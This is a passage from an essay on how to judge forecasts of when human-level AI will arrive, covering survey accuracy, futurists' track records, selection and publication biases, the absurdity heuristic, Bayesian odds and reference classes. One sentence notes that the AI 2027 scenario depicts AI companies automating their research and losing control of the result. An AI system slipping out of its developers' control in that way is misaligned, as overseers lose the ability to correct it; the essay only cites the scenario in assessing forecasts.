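The tournament's longer forecasts have other weaknesses. Superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that were settled soon afterward. The institute used *reciprocal scoring* to reward accuracy on distant questions. This method pays people for predicting what other good forecasters will say, so it doesn't penalize a mistake that everyone shares.

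Some of the answers also contradicted each other. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. An event can't be less likely when it has thirty more years to happen. The experts made the same mistake by a wider margin, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100.

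### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

AI Digest's survey drew a very different group. Its 421 respondents came mostly through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Around the end of 2024, they forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. The last column in the table, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, gives the predicted change as a percentage of the actual change, so a perfect forecast would score 100% and a forecast of no change would score 0%.

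| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Predicted change ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
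| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | Almost 900% |

The group was close on most of the AI tests and far off on some of the wider effects. Late news partly explains its accuracy on FrontierMath, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% before some people had answered. But the forecast also accounts for 96% of the remaining rise.

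Extrapolation made the revenue forecast too low. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple again, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8. The starting figure was also out of date, though even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

The survey can't show whose date for AGI is right. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Cotra, whose model had given a median near 2050, came third out of the 421 respondents. A person can forecast test scores accurately and still believe the tests have little to do with the ability to hold a job.

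AI 2027, a bolder scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies automate their own research and lose control of the result. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, compared its measurable predictions for 2025 with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development predicted to take two years would take about three. One of the project's readers noted that revenue had grown faster than the scenario predicted.

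The authors graded their own predictions, and some grades may have been too lenient or too harsh. They judged many of the predictions about Agent-1, an imaginary AI system in the scenario, mostly correct. A reader objected that, on the project's own chart, Agent-1 could complete tasks of between a working week and a working month 80% of the time, and no real system came close. The worst grade was for the prediction of how much AI speeds up programmers. The authors said they had overestimated the speedup at the time of writing, because METR had not yet published a study in which AI slowed programmers down, and that this error had arguably made the grade too harsh.

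The 65% also needs to be compared with what others expected. If errors are measured as ratios, AI 2027 was closer to the truth than anyone who expected progress at less than about 42% of its pace, because the ratio of 0.42 to 0.65 is about the same as the ratio of 0.65 to 1. Someone who expected half its pace would have beaten it. The forecast for 2026 is a harder test. To keep up with the scenario, AI must be able to do coding tasks of about three working weeks, with 80% success, by the end of the year. In a newer model by the same authors, the required task length is about a year.

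### Older futurists

Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, looked for people who had made serious predictions but weren't famous for being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, and paid the research group Arb to search about a third of their nonfiction. Arb graded hundreds of predictions and rated the difficulty of each from one, for things people already knew, to five, for foresight without a trend to follow. Karnofsky considered only predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half of these right, and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky thought Asimov's successes were impressive but most of Heinlein's were obvious, such as his prediction that nobody would travel through time.

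Luu reached a much gloomier conclusion after going through Wikipedia's list of futurists. He gave Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others were too vague to score or had made too few predictions that had come due. For contrast, Luu chose some people he remembered being right, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored about 50%, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s. He thinks they did better because they knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes.

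The two reviews disagree less than their percentages suggest. They covered different people and used different grading standards, and neither had a numerical baseline, as Karnofsky acknowledges about his. Luu picked his good forecasters from memory because they had done well. They also had an easier task, since most of Yegge's predictions were for only five to ten years ahead.

Luu's criticism of extrapolation is more useful than his scores. He found that futurists who extended a trend often didn't know what was driving it. Dixon saw phone lines getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. Lines did get cheaper, but people had no use for so many. In 1970 Alvin Toffler extended the growth of population, the economy and travel speeds just as several of those trends were about to end.

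In 2002 Richard Albright reviewed the technological predictions that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had made in 1967 for the rest of the century. Those about computers and communications had done much better than the others, and Albright attributed this to steady improvement in the underlying technology. This supports extending trends in computing, but Kahn and Wiener were predicting products and services, and human-level AI is a much larger step.

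### Where extrapolation did better

The extrapolators most clearly outperformed other forecasters on the growth of compute and algorithms. The Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' answers about some of the inputs into Cotra's model and left her compute requirement unchanged. The median date for transformative AI was then about 2080, thirty years later than in her original report. Because the requirement was the same, the later date means that the superforecasters expected effective compute to grow more slowly than Cotra did. Her growth estimate was already much too low, so theirs must have been further off.

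When Cotra published her report in 2020, Metaculus users, most of whom had no comparable model, expected general AI in the late 2030s or early 2040s. If general AI arrives around 2030, their forecast will have been about ten years closer than hers. But their forecast was unstable, so the baseline depends on the month in which a judge consults Metaculus. On the easier of the site's two main questions about general AI, the date fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 came out, then rose again before dropping sharply in April 2022. Alexander says users cut 20 years from their estimate and added 15 back for almost no reason.

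Extrapolators have also done well at predicting test scores a year ahead. The AI Digest group came close on most measures, while the researchers of 2022 had expected far slower progress. Extrapolators did worse at predicting what people would do with the technology, as Kurzweil did with virtual reality and the AI Digest group did with public concern. Forecasts of human-level AI depend on both kinds of judgment. Extrapolators mostly gave earlier dates for it than the researchers did, but the two groups' accuracy can't be compared until people agree that such a system exists or the early dates have passed.

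## Correcting for which forecasts get published and remembered

Every comparison so far has used forecasts that somebody published and somebody else later found. Other people considered the same question but never wrote down a date, or wrote one that nobody remembers. These missing forecasts matter because chance alone doesn't decide which forecasts get published and remembered. We see a forecast only if its author joined the field and named a date in public, and other people then collected and repeated it. Each step favors some dates over others, so the forecasts we see are not a fair sample of all the forecasts people made. This distortion is called a *selection effect*.

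### Who enters the field

People who think human-level AI is close have more reason to spend a career on it than people who think it is centuries away. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI researchers' predicted dates are too early because part of their optimism came before their expertise. The effect should be stronger among people who work specifically on AGI.

In a collection of public predictions, the median AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers gave dates several decades earlier than people outside the field. The second gap is less certain because the collection has so few outsiders. Of its 41 statements since 2000, 16 came from AI researchers, 13 from AGI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else.

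AI Impacts treats these gaps as roughly the largest the bias could be, because AGI researchers may know something that others don't, and wishful thinking could make their dates earlier. Some of the gap may also come from excessive pessimism among people who stayed out of the field. But AI Impacts thinks most of the bias is in the forecasts of people who entered it, because when a small group of optimists leaves a large population, the average view of everyone else barely changes.

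The argument applies only to the extent that a forecast depends on personal judgment. A compute extrapolation should depend on it less, since anyone can check the price of chips. But Cotra used judgment to choose both the weights on her anchors and her adjustment for algorithmic progress, so an optimist and a pessimist could use the same model and get dates decades apart.

### Who names a date in public

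People tend to state the beliefs they think others don't share. This favors very early and very late dates over ordinary ones, according to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. Concern about AI favors only early dates, because someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a more urgent reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers prefer alarming books. People who think human-level AI is impossible, or that its arrival is too uncertain to date, often say nothing.

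This bias should affect surveys less, because people answer when asked, usually anonymously, and agree to take part before they see the questions. AI Impacts therefore compared surveys with voluntary public statements and found that the surveys' median dates were later, by less than a decade "at a very rough estimate". Surveys are still subject to the bias in who enters the field, since about 80% of those AI Impacts had recorded were of AI or AGI researchers.

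So the median of a set of public statements by AGI researchers could be too early by between zero and almost 30 years. That correction applies to a group's median, so a judge shouldn't simply add it to one person's date. Moving Legg's forecast from 2028 to 2048 because he works on AGI would assume that his bias equals the largest estimate for his group, and that none of the difference comes from what he knows.

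### Which predictions get collected

People who collect forecasts can add their own bias by leaving out *reverse predictions*, which say that AI will not arrive by some date. Kurzweil has a public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass as human in conversation. One collection recorded Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction and left out Kapor's. The same collection contained several estimates of 70 years from a group who had apparently had to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", but it left out the people who gave either of the last two answers.

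Suppose that 10 of 40 people choose "within 70 years", 20 choose "much later" and 10 choose "never". A collector who records only the answers with dates then has ten predictions of 70 years, although three-quarters of the group chose "much later" or "never". If the question had asked about 30 years instead, the collector would have had a set of 30-year predictions from the same group.

Even a careful collector can't always avoid this. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and expect AI in a different decade of the century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because it will be part of the world they describe. Anyone who collects predictions from these books will find a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten writers is about 2050.

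*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzes the best-known collection of AI predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) searched the literature systematically and found 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, 62 from experts and 33 from non-experts.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the 50% year if the forecaster gave one. When someone predicted only a lesser AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unadjusted, reasoning that the collection had about as many of one as of the other.

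He and Sotala then tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. One, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and they concluded that the law was false.

The other joke is that AI is always about twenty years away, which is near enough to make the work matter and far enough for the forecaster to avoid embarrassment. The predictions fit this joke better. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and the number of years they had given for AI to arrive was distributed in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that experts had no special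 skill at predicting when AI would arrive and that the latest predictions probably contained the same errors as the old ones.

Those inferences are weaker than the counts. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) warns that errors in the analysis put the match between expert and non-expert predictions in doubt, and adds that laypeople might get their dates from experts anyway. The failed predictions aren't a fair comparison either, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed. A 1970 prediction for 2020, for example, could not be among the fifteen.

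The cluster of forecasts around twenty years may also come more from which forecasts get published than from how forecasters think. If people who expect AI in a century mostly keep quiet, and few people predict it in five years, the published dates will fall mostly in between, even if every forecaster reasoned honestly. AI Impacts considers the evidence for a cluster weak and sees little sign that a bias causes it.

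### Which predictions get repeated

Forecasters have good reason to remind people of their surprising successes, but almost nobody gains by keeping a list of someone else's failures. The economist Steven Levitt made this point on the podcast Freakonomics, using his mother as an example. She predicted a stock market crash every year for fifteen years, was right twice, and talked mostly about those two, and he had to remind her of the other thirteen.

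Forecasts also lose their qualifications when people repeat them. A footnote on the front page of *AI 2027* gave its authors' median dates for AGI as somewhat later than 2027, but anyone who repeats the title passes on only the year. Before the event, people repeat the most startling dates, which for AI are usually the early ones, and afterwards they repeat whichever dates turned out to be right.

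### Why a correct prediction can be a bad sign

Reputation is the last filter, because people listen to forecasters who have been right about something big. The economist Nouriel Roubini warned in 2006 of a housing bust and a nasty recession, and became famous when both happened. Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, reviewed some of his later predictions. In January 2009 Roubini expected oil to stay below $40 a barrel all year, and it ended the year at almost $80. That March he expected the S&P 500 share index to fall below 600 within the year, and it closed above 1,115. A journalist picked out these few misses, so they are no fairer a sample of his forecasts than his one famous success, and they don't prove that he is a bad forecaster.

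*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare and the evidence for them is usually unreliable, so people who weigh everything they know seldom predict one. People who overreact to the evidence predict extreme events often, and therefore get more of them right.

Suppose outcomes vary around zero with a variance of 1, and each forecaster sees a signal equal to the outcome plus noise that also has a variance of 1. Half of the variation in the signal is noise, so the best prediction is half the signal. A careful forecaster predicts that and has an average squared error of 0.5, while a forecaster who takes the signal at face value has an average squared error of 1. But when the outcome is 2, which is unusually high, the careful forecaster's average squared error rises to 1.25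 and the other's is still 1. Anyone who checks only the extreme outcomes will therefore pick the forecaster who is worse overall.

Denrell and Fang also ran two laboratory experiments, and the results fit the model. Denrell (2013) wrote in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that people whose wild predictions came true were remembered for their successes but were on average the worst predictors.

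For real forecasts, Denrell and Fang used the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of about 50 economists, who predict figures such as inflation and unemployment every six months. They took the seven surveys from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. The economist who correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other economists.

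The top forecaster in the last survey, Sung Won Sohn, had predicted high inflation when most of his colleagues expected it to fall. He got the idea on a visit to a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two rankings before that, he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

An unsigned review on the blog Daily Speculations objected that three years of data were too few. It also objected to the main statistic, a correlation of 0.53 between a forecaster's record on extreme calls and the size of the forecaster's average error. The reviewer argued that people who often stray far from the consensus will usually have large errors, so the correlation was bound to appear. The first objection is fair, especially since the period contains nothing like the crash of 2008. The second nearly restates Denrell and Fang's own view, which is that correct extreme calls and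 bad forecasting come from the same habit, not that one causes the other.

Later theoretical work supports them. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who used the available information perfectly with an "extremist" who had the same information but always added 2.5 to the forecast. Over all outcomes, the extremist's average error was 2.51, against 0.64 for the other forecaster. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35.

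Lerch and colleagues note that the problem is worst where the predictable part of an outcome is small compared with the noise. Denrell makes the same point by contrasting sprinting, where nobody wins an Olympic race by luck, with trading, where someone unskilled can have a brilliant year. He also defends the statistician Nate Silver, who correctly predicted the 2012 presidential result in all 50 states, because Silver was saying more precisely what many others were saying, rather than going against the crowd.

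### A thousand forecasters

The size of the effect depends on how many reckless forecasters there are. Suppose that 1,000 people make predictions about an event that happens in 5% of rounds. A hundred of them predict it every time. The other 900 are careful. They predict it in only 1% of rounds, and when they do they are right half the time. On average, each round gives:

| | Predict it every time | Careful |
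|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 900 |
| Predictions that the event will happen | 100 | 9 |
| Correct ones | 5 | 4.5 |
| False alarms | 95 | 4.5 |

Someone who hears only about the successes hears from the reckless tenth of forecasters 53% of the time. A forecaster who has made a correct call therefore has a 47% chance of being careful, down from 90% for one chosen at random.

The successful forecasters' next warning is worth even less, because it has roughly a 5% chance of coming true, no better than the base rate. The reckless forecasters predict the event again in the next round, while the careful ones hardly ever do, so about 99% of the new warnings come from the reckless group.

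Requiring a second success makes the problem worse. Over twenty rounds, about 26 reckless people and 4 careful ones will, on average, make at least two correct calls, so 87% of them are reckless.

These figures depend on how common recklessness is. With 10 reckless people and 990 careful ones, careful people would make 91% of the correct calls. A correct call would still lower the chance that the forecaster is careful, from 99% to 91%, but that would be no reason to ignore the person. In either case, after a few rounds, anybody with a success and no false alarms must be careful.

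### Does this apply to Moravec and Legg?

Moravec and Legg don't look much like reckless forecasters. They made few forecasts about human-level AI and explained how they reached them, so a reader can check the inputs as well as the predicted dates. Moravec based his successful hardware forecast on a price trend and an estimate of the brain's power, which is better evidence than a visit to a company.

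Someone who makes only one prediction can also be right by luck. If enough people each name a different year for AGI, one of them will be right, and people will want to know how that person did it. Cato Unbound, an online magazine, says political pundits make so many predictions that a few are bound to come true.

Legg's date is also less unusual than it looks. His 2028 was nineteen years away in 2009, and Kurzweil's 2029 was twenty-four years away when he published it in 2005. In Armstrong and Sotala's collection, 36% of all dated predictions, including many by people with no expertise, were for 16 to 25 years ahead. If AGI arrives in 2028, people who simply guessed around 2009 that it was about twenty years off will have been just as accurate, so the method would deserve less credit than Legg's success alone suggests.

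Legg has one advantage over those people, which is that he has given about the same date since 2009 (if he meant minimal AGI all along). Someone who always thinks AI is twenty years away has to keep moving the date. Moravec's 1988 forecast put human-level robots fifty years away, well outside the band.

A judge would need two lists to find out how much luck was involved. The first would contain every prediction Moravec and Legg have made on any subject, right or wrong, including Moravec's 1976 essay and the lizard-brained household robots he expected by 2010. The second would contain every forecast that extrapolated computing power to a requirement estimated from the brain, whatever date it gave, including Good's failed forecast.

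The second list may be short for Moravec. The search mentioned earlier found only one other forecaster between 1971 and 1992, so his is unlikely to be just the lucky forecast among many published ones. But no search can find people who did the same calculation, disliked the answer and never published it. Kurzweil and Legg wrote when the method was more popular, so there are more rival forecasts to count for them.

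### Funny failures and hindsight

Some predictions are remembered because they failed. Armstrong and Sotala quote an unnamed Boeing engineer who is supposed to have said "There will never be a bigger plane built" about the 247, which held ten people. People also dug up what skeptics had once said about Elvis Presley and the Beatles. Denrell thinks those skeptics were probably sensible, since the information they had gave little sign that the musicians would succeed. A talent scout who turned down every unknown band would be right nearly every time, but people would remember the scout for rejecting a band that became famous.

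AI forecasters who gave early dates get the same treatment, and Moravec is still mocked for a date that his book gave only for a supercomputer. People who expected nothing to come of AI mostly didn't write about it, so they left few forecasts to mock. As long as AGI hasn't arrived, the absence of their forecasts makes the people who did publish look more foolish than a full record would. If AGI arrives soon, the much larger number of people who didn't expect it will mostly have no wrong forecasts on record.

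*Hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened, then distorts how people judge the forecasts that are still remembered. Duncan Watts, a researcher at Yahoo, observed in *The Measure of All Things* that people in the fashion business almost never check their predictions of trends, and can explain a trend only after it has appeared. The explanation then makes the trend seem to have been predictable.

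Hindsight affects how we judge an AI forecast's method as well as its date. Computing power seems the obvious thing to extrapolate now that very large training runs have produced capable systems. It was much less obvious in 1988, when a forecaster could also have extrapolated the number of researchers, or the number of rules that programmers could write by hand. Somebody was likely to choose the right trend, which reduces the credit Moravec deserves for choosing it, but so few people did that the choice was probably not easy.

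### Building a fairer sample

The surest remedy is to choose the forecasts before anyone knows how they will turn out. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for politics. Starting in 1988, he recruited nearly 300 experts, promised them anonymity, and asked them set questions about dozens of countries. Their roughly 80,000 predictions were a little better than random guessing and mostly a little worse than a rule that predicted no change. The experts couldn't leave out their misses, and since nobody would learn their names, they had nothing to gain from a spectacular guess.

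It is too late to do this properly for old forecasts, but a judge can still set the rules before scoring them. The judge might include every dated prediction of human-level AI in certain journals and books between 1970 and 2010, and decide beforehand how to read vague wording. Tetlock says that people take the word "could" to mean anything from a 1% chance to a 60% chance, so a judge without such a rule can easily be generous to a favorite.

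*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted and then averaging the outcomes, which tests calibration. Most people instead wait for a striking event and then ask who predicted it. This rewards forecasters who exaggerate, since nobody examines their warnings when nothing happens.

The judge can't yet test forecasts of AGI itself this way, so they have to group forecasts of nearer events, such as test scores, prices and the size of training runs.

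Hiding the forecaster's name helps keep reputation from influencing the judge. When that is impossible, Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that the same prediction came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If it becomes more or less convincing, the judge has been responding to who made it. They recommend this test for predictions by non-experts, whose opinions carry no authority, but it would be just as useful for predictions by an expert with one famous success.

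Finally, the sample should include the people who answered "never" or "much later". Their answers are hard to average, since "never" has no date, but a median can include them. Suppose five people answer 2030, 2035, 2045, "after 2100" and "never". Their median is 2045. Dropping the last two because they didn't name a year would change the median to 2035.

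## Judging a forecast that sounds absurd

A judge who has assembled a fair sample of old forecasts still has to decide how much to believe a new one. If someone predicts that machines will be able to do nearly all human work within a few years, many people will call the forecast absurd before they look at the evidence. Their reaction may be evidence against the forecast, so the judge needs to know what causes it and how often forecasts that provoke it turn out to be wrong.

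### What the feeling measures

The *absurdity heuristic* is the habit of judging a claim false because it sounds unlike anything familiar. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, compared it to the way people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. For example, an egg unscrambling itself feels impossible because nobody has seen it happen. If he is right, a claim feels more absurd the further it is from what people have experienced.

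He also suspected that people feel it more strongly when they might be being tricked. A stranger who claims to have seen a little blue man in the street is odd, but he becomes alarming if he wants your wallet and promises that the little blue man will bring you a pot of gold. AI forecasts often come from people who want money or a change in policy, which may be one reason the forecasts provoke such strong objections.

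The heuristic usually works, but Yudkowsky described three situations in which it misleads:

- Someone knows the underlying laws. Most things fall, but anyone who can calculate the forces on a helium balloon should trust the calculation that it will rise.
- Someone has other abstract evidence, such as a body of research, that ought to outweigh a first impression.
- The familiar surface of things is itself changing. Yudkowsky thought this was true of any forecast that looks fifty years ahead.

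His example of the first was the radio pioneer Lee de Forest. In 1913, accusers called de Forest's sale of stock in his company fraud, partly because he had said that radio would carry the human voice across the Atlantic before many years had passed.

Yudkowsky wrote that none of the 20th century's surprises had broken the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850, so he did not conclude that anything can happen. One of his readers pointed out that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. Even a well-tested law can need revising, though this one changed much less than people's picture of daily life did.

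### Is "I don't know" better?

Yudkowsky also claimed that, over the last few centuries, the heuristic had done worse than assigning equal probability to every possible outcome, so people would have done better to say "I don't know".

A reader replied that this was true only of a selected sample, the things that once looked absurd and then happened, and that a fair test would include every prediction made in 1900. Another reader quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown."

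Who is right depends on how often strange claims come true and how confidently people reject them. Suppose one in ten comes true. The table shows the probability that different judges would have given to the actual results of ten such claims, which is the product of their probabilities for each result.

| Probability given to each claim | Probability given to the actual results | Compared with answering 50% |
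|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.098% | Equal |
| 10% | 3.9% | 40 times better |
| 1% | 0.91% | 9 times better |
| 0.1% | 0.099% | About equal |
| 0.01% | 0.010% | 10 times worse |

Someone who gives every strange claim a 1% chance is too confident and does about four times worse than someone who says 10%, but still easily beats someone who always says 50%. Yudkowsky's claim holds only for people who take "absurd" to mean less than one chance in a thousand. His "I don't know" also isn't quite the same as 50%, because a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over many possible futures gives very little to each, including the strange ones.

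One of the readers distinguished two senses of "absurd." An absurd claim may sound implausible, which is some evidence against it, or it may have almost no chance of being true. A forecast about the distant future can be absurd in only the first sense.

### Why nobody can do without it

Alexander defended the heuristic after a reader objected to his mockery of Neom, a Saudi plan that included a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, he imagined replacing the mockery with a calculation that the building would cost ten times its budget. That calculation assumes that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check this by studying Saudi construction costs, but he would then have to assume that they had no secret building technology. Every argument against Neom eventually relies on rejecting some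 possibility only because it seems absurd.

His practical answer was to stop arguing at the first point where the audience agrees. He expected nearly all his readers to think Neom was a bad idea, so mockery was enough. When he was young, a friend had recommended a book that claimed to prove extrasensory perception, and the rebuttals he found were only mockery, which was useless to him because the question was in dispute. The same applies to AI forecasts because informed people now disagree about them. Someone who only mocks a predicted date gives the other side no reason to change its mind.

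For a person thinking alone, Alexander offered what he called parts of a mediocre answer:

- Record predictions, to find out whether the things you give a 1% chance happen a third of the time.
- Reconsider when someone you trust brings you facts.
- Occasionally check a belief you feel sure of.
- Ask why the claim came to your attention. You can dismiss a guess that a random number up to a million will be 282,058, because nobody had a reason to pick it. But the Saudi government planned to spend $500 billion on Neom, and a skeptic has to explain why.

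Relying on other people's judgment works only if you choose the right people. In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist, went to a conference where many participants expected AI to transform the world, and he wrote an article warning that this was distracting them from helping the poor. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) tried to work out why he had been wrong. He had assumed that if the matter were so serious, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding to it. He had also distrusted any argument that required several leaps of imagination. He now has much more trust in the people he dismissed. He is extremely skeptical when they predict that the economy will grow by 30% a year, but he is willing to consider it, which he would not have been in 2015.

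That change is modest and reasonable, but it rests largely on one success by one community. Matthews also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose predictions went badly. He now works for the foundation that employed Cotra.

### The rule in odds

Probability theory has a rule for how far evidence should change a belief:

> new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior* is the probability given to a claim before considering the evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.

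Suppose a judge gives a 2% prior to the claim that AGI will arrive within ten years. The odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The judge then learns that the length of the tasks AI can do is growing exponentially, and thinks this growth would be ten times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. The odds become 10 to 49, which is a probability of about 17%.

A second piece of evidence with a ratio of 10 would raise the odds to 100 to 49, a probability of 67%, but only if it is independent of the first. The second piece might be that the same AI systems are also scoring higher on other tests. Both results would then reflect much the same trend, so anyone who knew about the first would have expected the second, whether or not AGI was near. In that case the second might deserve a ratio of only 2, making the odds 20 to 49, or 29%. Two people who agree on the prior and on every fact can therefore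 reach 29% and 67% because they disagree about how much the facts overlap.

The rule also shows the problem with dismissing a forecast outright. Someone who starts at one in a million and accepts both ratios of 10 still ends up at only one in ten thousand. That person has settled the question by choosing the prior, and so needs to defend that choice.

### Hume, Sagan and strong evidence

The philosopher David Hume argued in 1748 that nobody should believe a report of a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the report to be false. Suppose a miracle has a prior probability of one in a million, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a witness would report it if it hadn't happened. The report multiplies the odds of the miracle by at most 1,000, to about 1 to 1,000. The miracle would be more likely than not only if a false report were less likely than the miracle itself, with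 a chance below one in a million.

Sagan popularized a shorter version, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." If the odds against a claim are a million to one, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio above a million to make the claim probable.

People meet that standard every day, though it sounds impossible. In *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu uses his own name as an example. Perhaps one person in a million is called Mark Xu. After he introduces himself, most people would probably bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's license has that name on it. If that bet is reasonable, his introduction had a likelihood ratio of 20 million.

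Several people objected when Xu published this. Satvik Beri, who works in data science, warned that people become overconfident when they add up many small, correlated pieces of evidence. Xu had suggested that a trader might easily find enough evidence to be 50% sure of being in the top 1%. (Xu put the necessary ratio at 200, but 99 is enough.) Beri replied that markets behave similarly for long periods, so even a year of excellent returns is weak evidence about the next year. The trend in AI since 2019 could be misleading in the same way if all of it comes from a few years of unusually fast growth in spending.

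Marcello Herreshoff objected that evidence can easily make an unlikely idea worth considering, but that making it nearly certain is much harder. If one person in a thousand carries a perfect forgery of somebody else's license, inspecting a stranger's license can't make you more than 99.9% sure of their name. AI tests have a similar limit. A system that is excellent at tests but can't hold down a job could get the same scores as one that can do both, so higher scores on the same kind of test can't show which one the developers have built.

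*Weak evidence is common*, a parody of Xu's essay, gives the example of asking someone "Are you evil?" The answer "no" is fairly strong evidence that the person speaks English but weak evidence that they aren't evil. Similarly, a record score in mathematics is strong evidence about an AI's mathematical ability but much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### Where the prior comes from

Someone judging a forecast usually gets a prior from a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar to the present one. The choice of class can matter more than the evidence, as three possible classes for "AGI within ten years" show.

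One is failed AI predictions. Laplace's rule turns the fifteen failures in Armstrong and Sotala's collection into a 1/17 chance of success, or 6%.

Another is *general-purpose technologies*, which change most of the economy rather than one industry. Counting steam power, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer gives four in about 250 years, or a 15% chance of a new one in any decade. But AI could be as important as electricity and still fall well short of AGI.

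The third is long-running trends. By the rule of thumb described earlier, a trend in training compute that began in 2010 has a 62% chance of lasting another ten years. If the judge thinks there is an even chance that ten more years of growth would be enough for AGI, the prior is 31%.

| Reference class | Prior | After evidence with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed AI predictions | 6% | 38% |
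| General-purpose technologies | 15% | 64% |
| Long-running trends | 31% | 82% |

The prior in the last row already accounts for the growth of compute. The tenfold evidence in that row would have to come from something else, because using compute growth again would count the same fact twice.

Each class also has a weakness. The failed predictions were mostly made when computers were far weaker, and a record of missed dates shows only that people expect things too early. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose own forecast comes up below, list 31 predictions of self-driving cars made since 1940. By 2023, 27 had proved too early and the other four were undecided. Laplace's rule would give the next such prediction a 3% chance of coming true on time, but eight of the 31 came from Tesla's chief executive, so they aren't 31 separate tests. The class of trends is biased the other way, toward believing a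 forecast, because people remember the trends that lasted.

It helps to choose a reference class before seeing what forecast it gives, and to try more than one. If a forecast looks probable under one class and very unlikely under another, the disagreement is about which past cases resemble AI, and more evidence about AI's test scores may not resolve it.

### Are we living at a special time?

The broadest reference class is everyone who will ever live. The philosopher William MacAskill used it to argue against the idea that the present is the turning point of all history. He first made the argument in a 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and expanded it in a later book chapter.

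MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, asks whether people today are among the most influential who will ever live, perhaps the top million. He measures influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources now rather than investing it. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior probability is one in a hundred million. If humanity settles other stars and a trillion trillion are still to come, the prior probability is one in a million trillion, about the chance of being dealt a royal flush three times in a row.

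Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten requires a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. (MacAskill calls this ratio a Bayes factor. A footnote in his chapter wrongly defines the term as the odds after the evidence, but his arithmetic uses the right definition.) By comparison, a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a ratio of about 3. MacAskill thinks the informal arguments about AI and other dangers can't justify a ratio millions of times larger.

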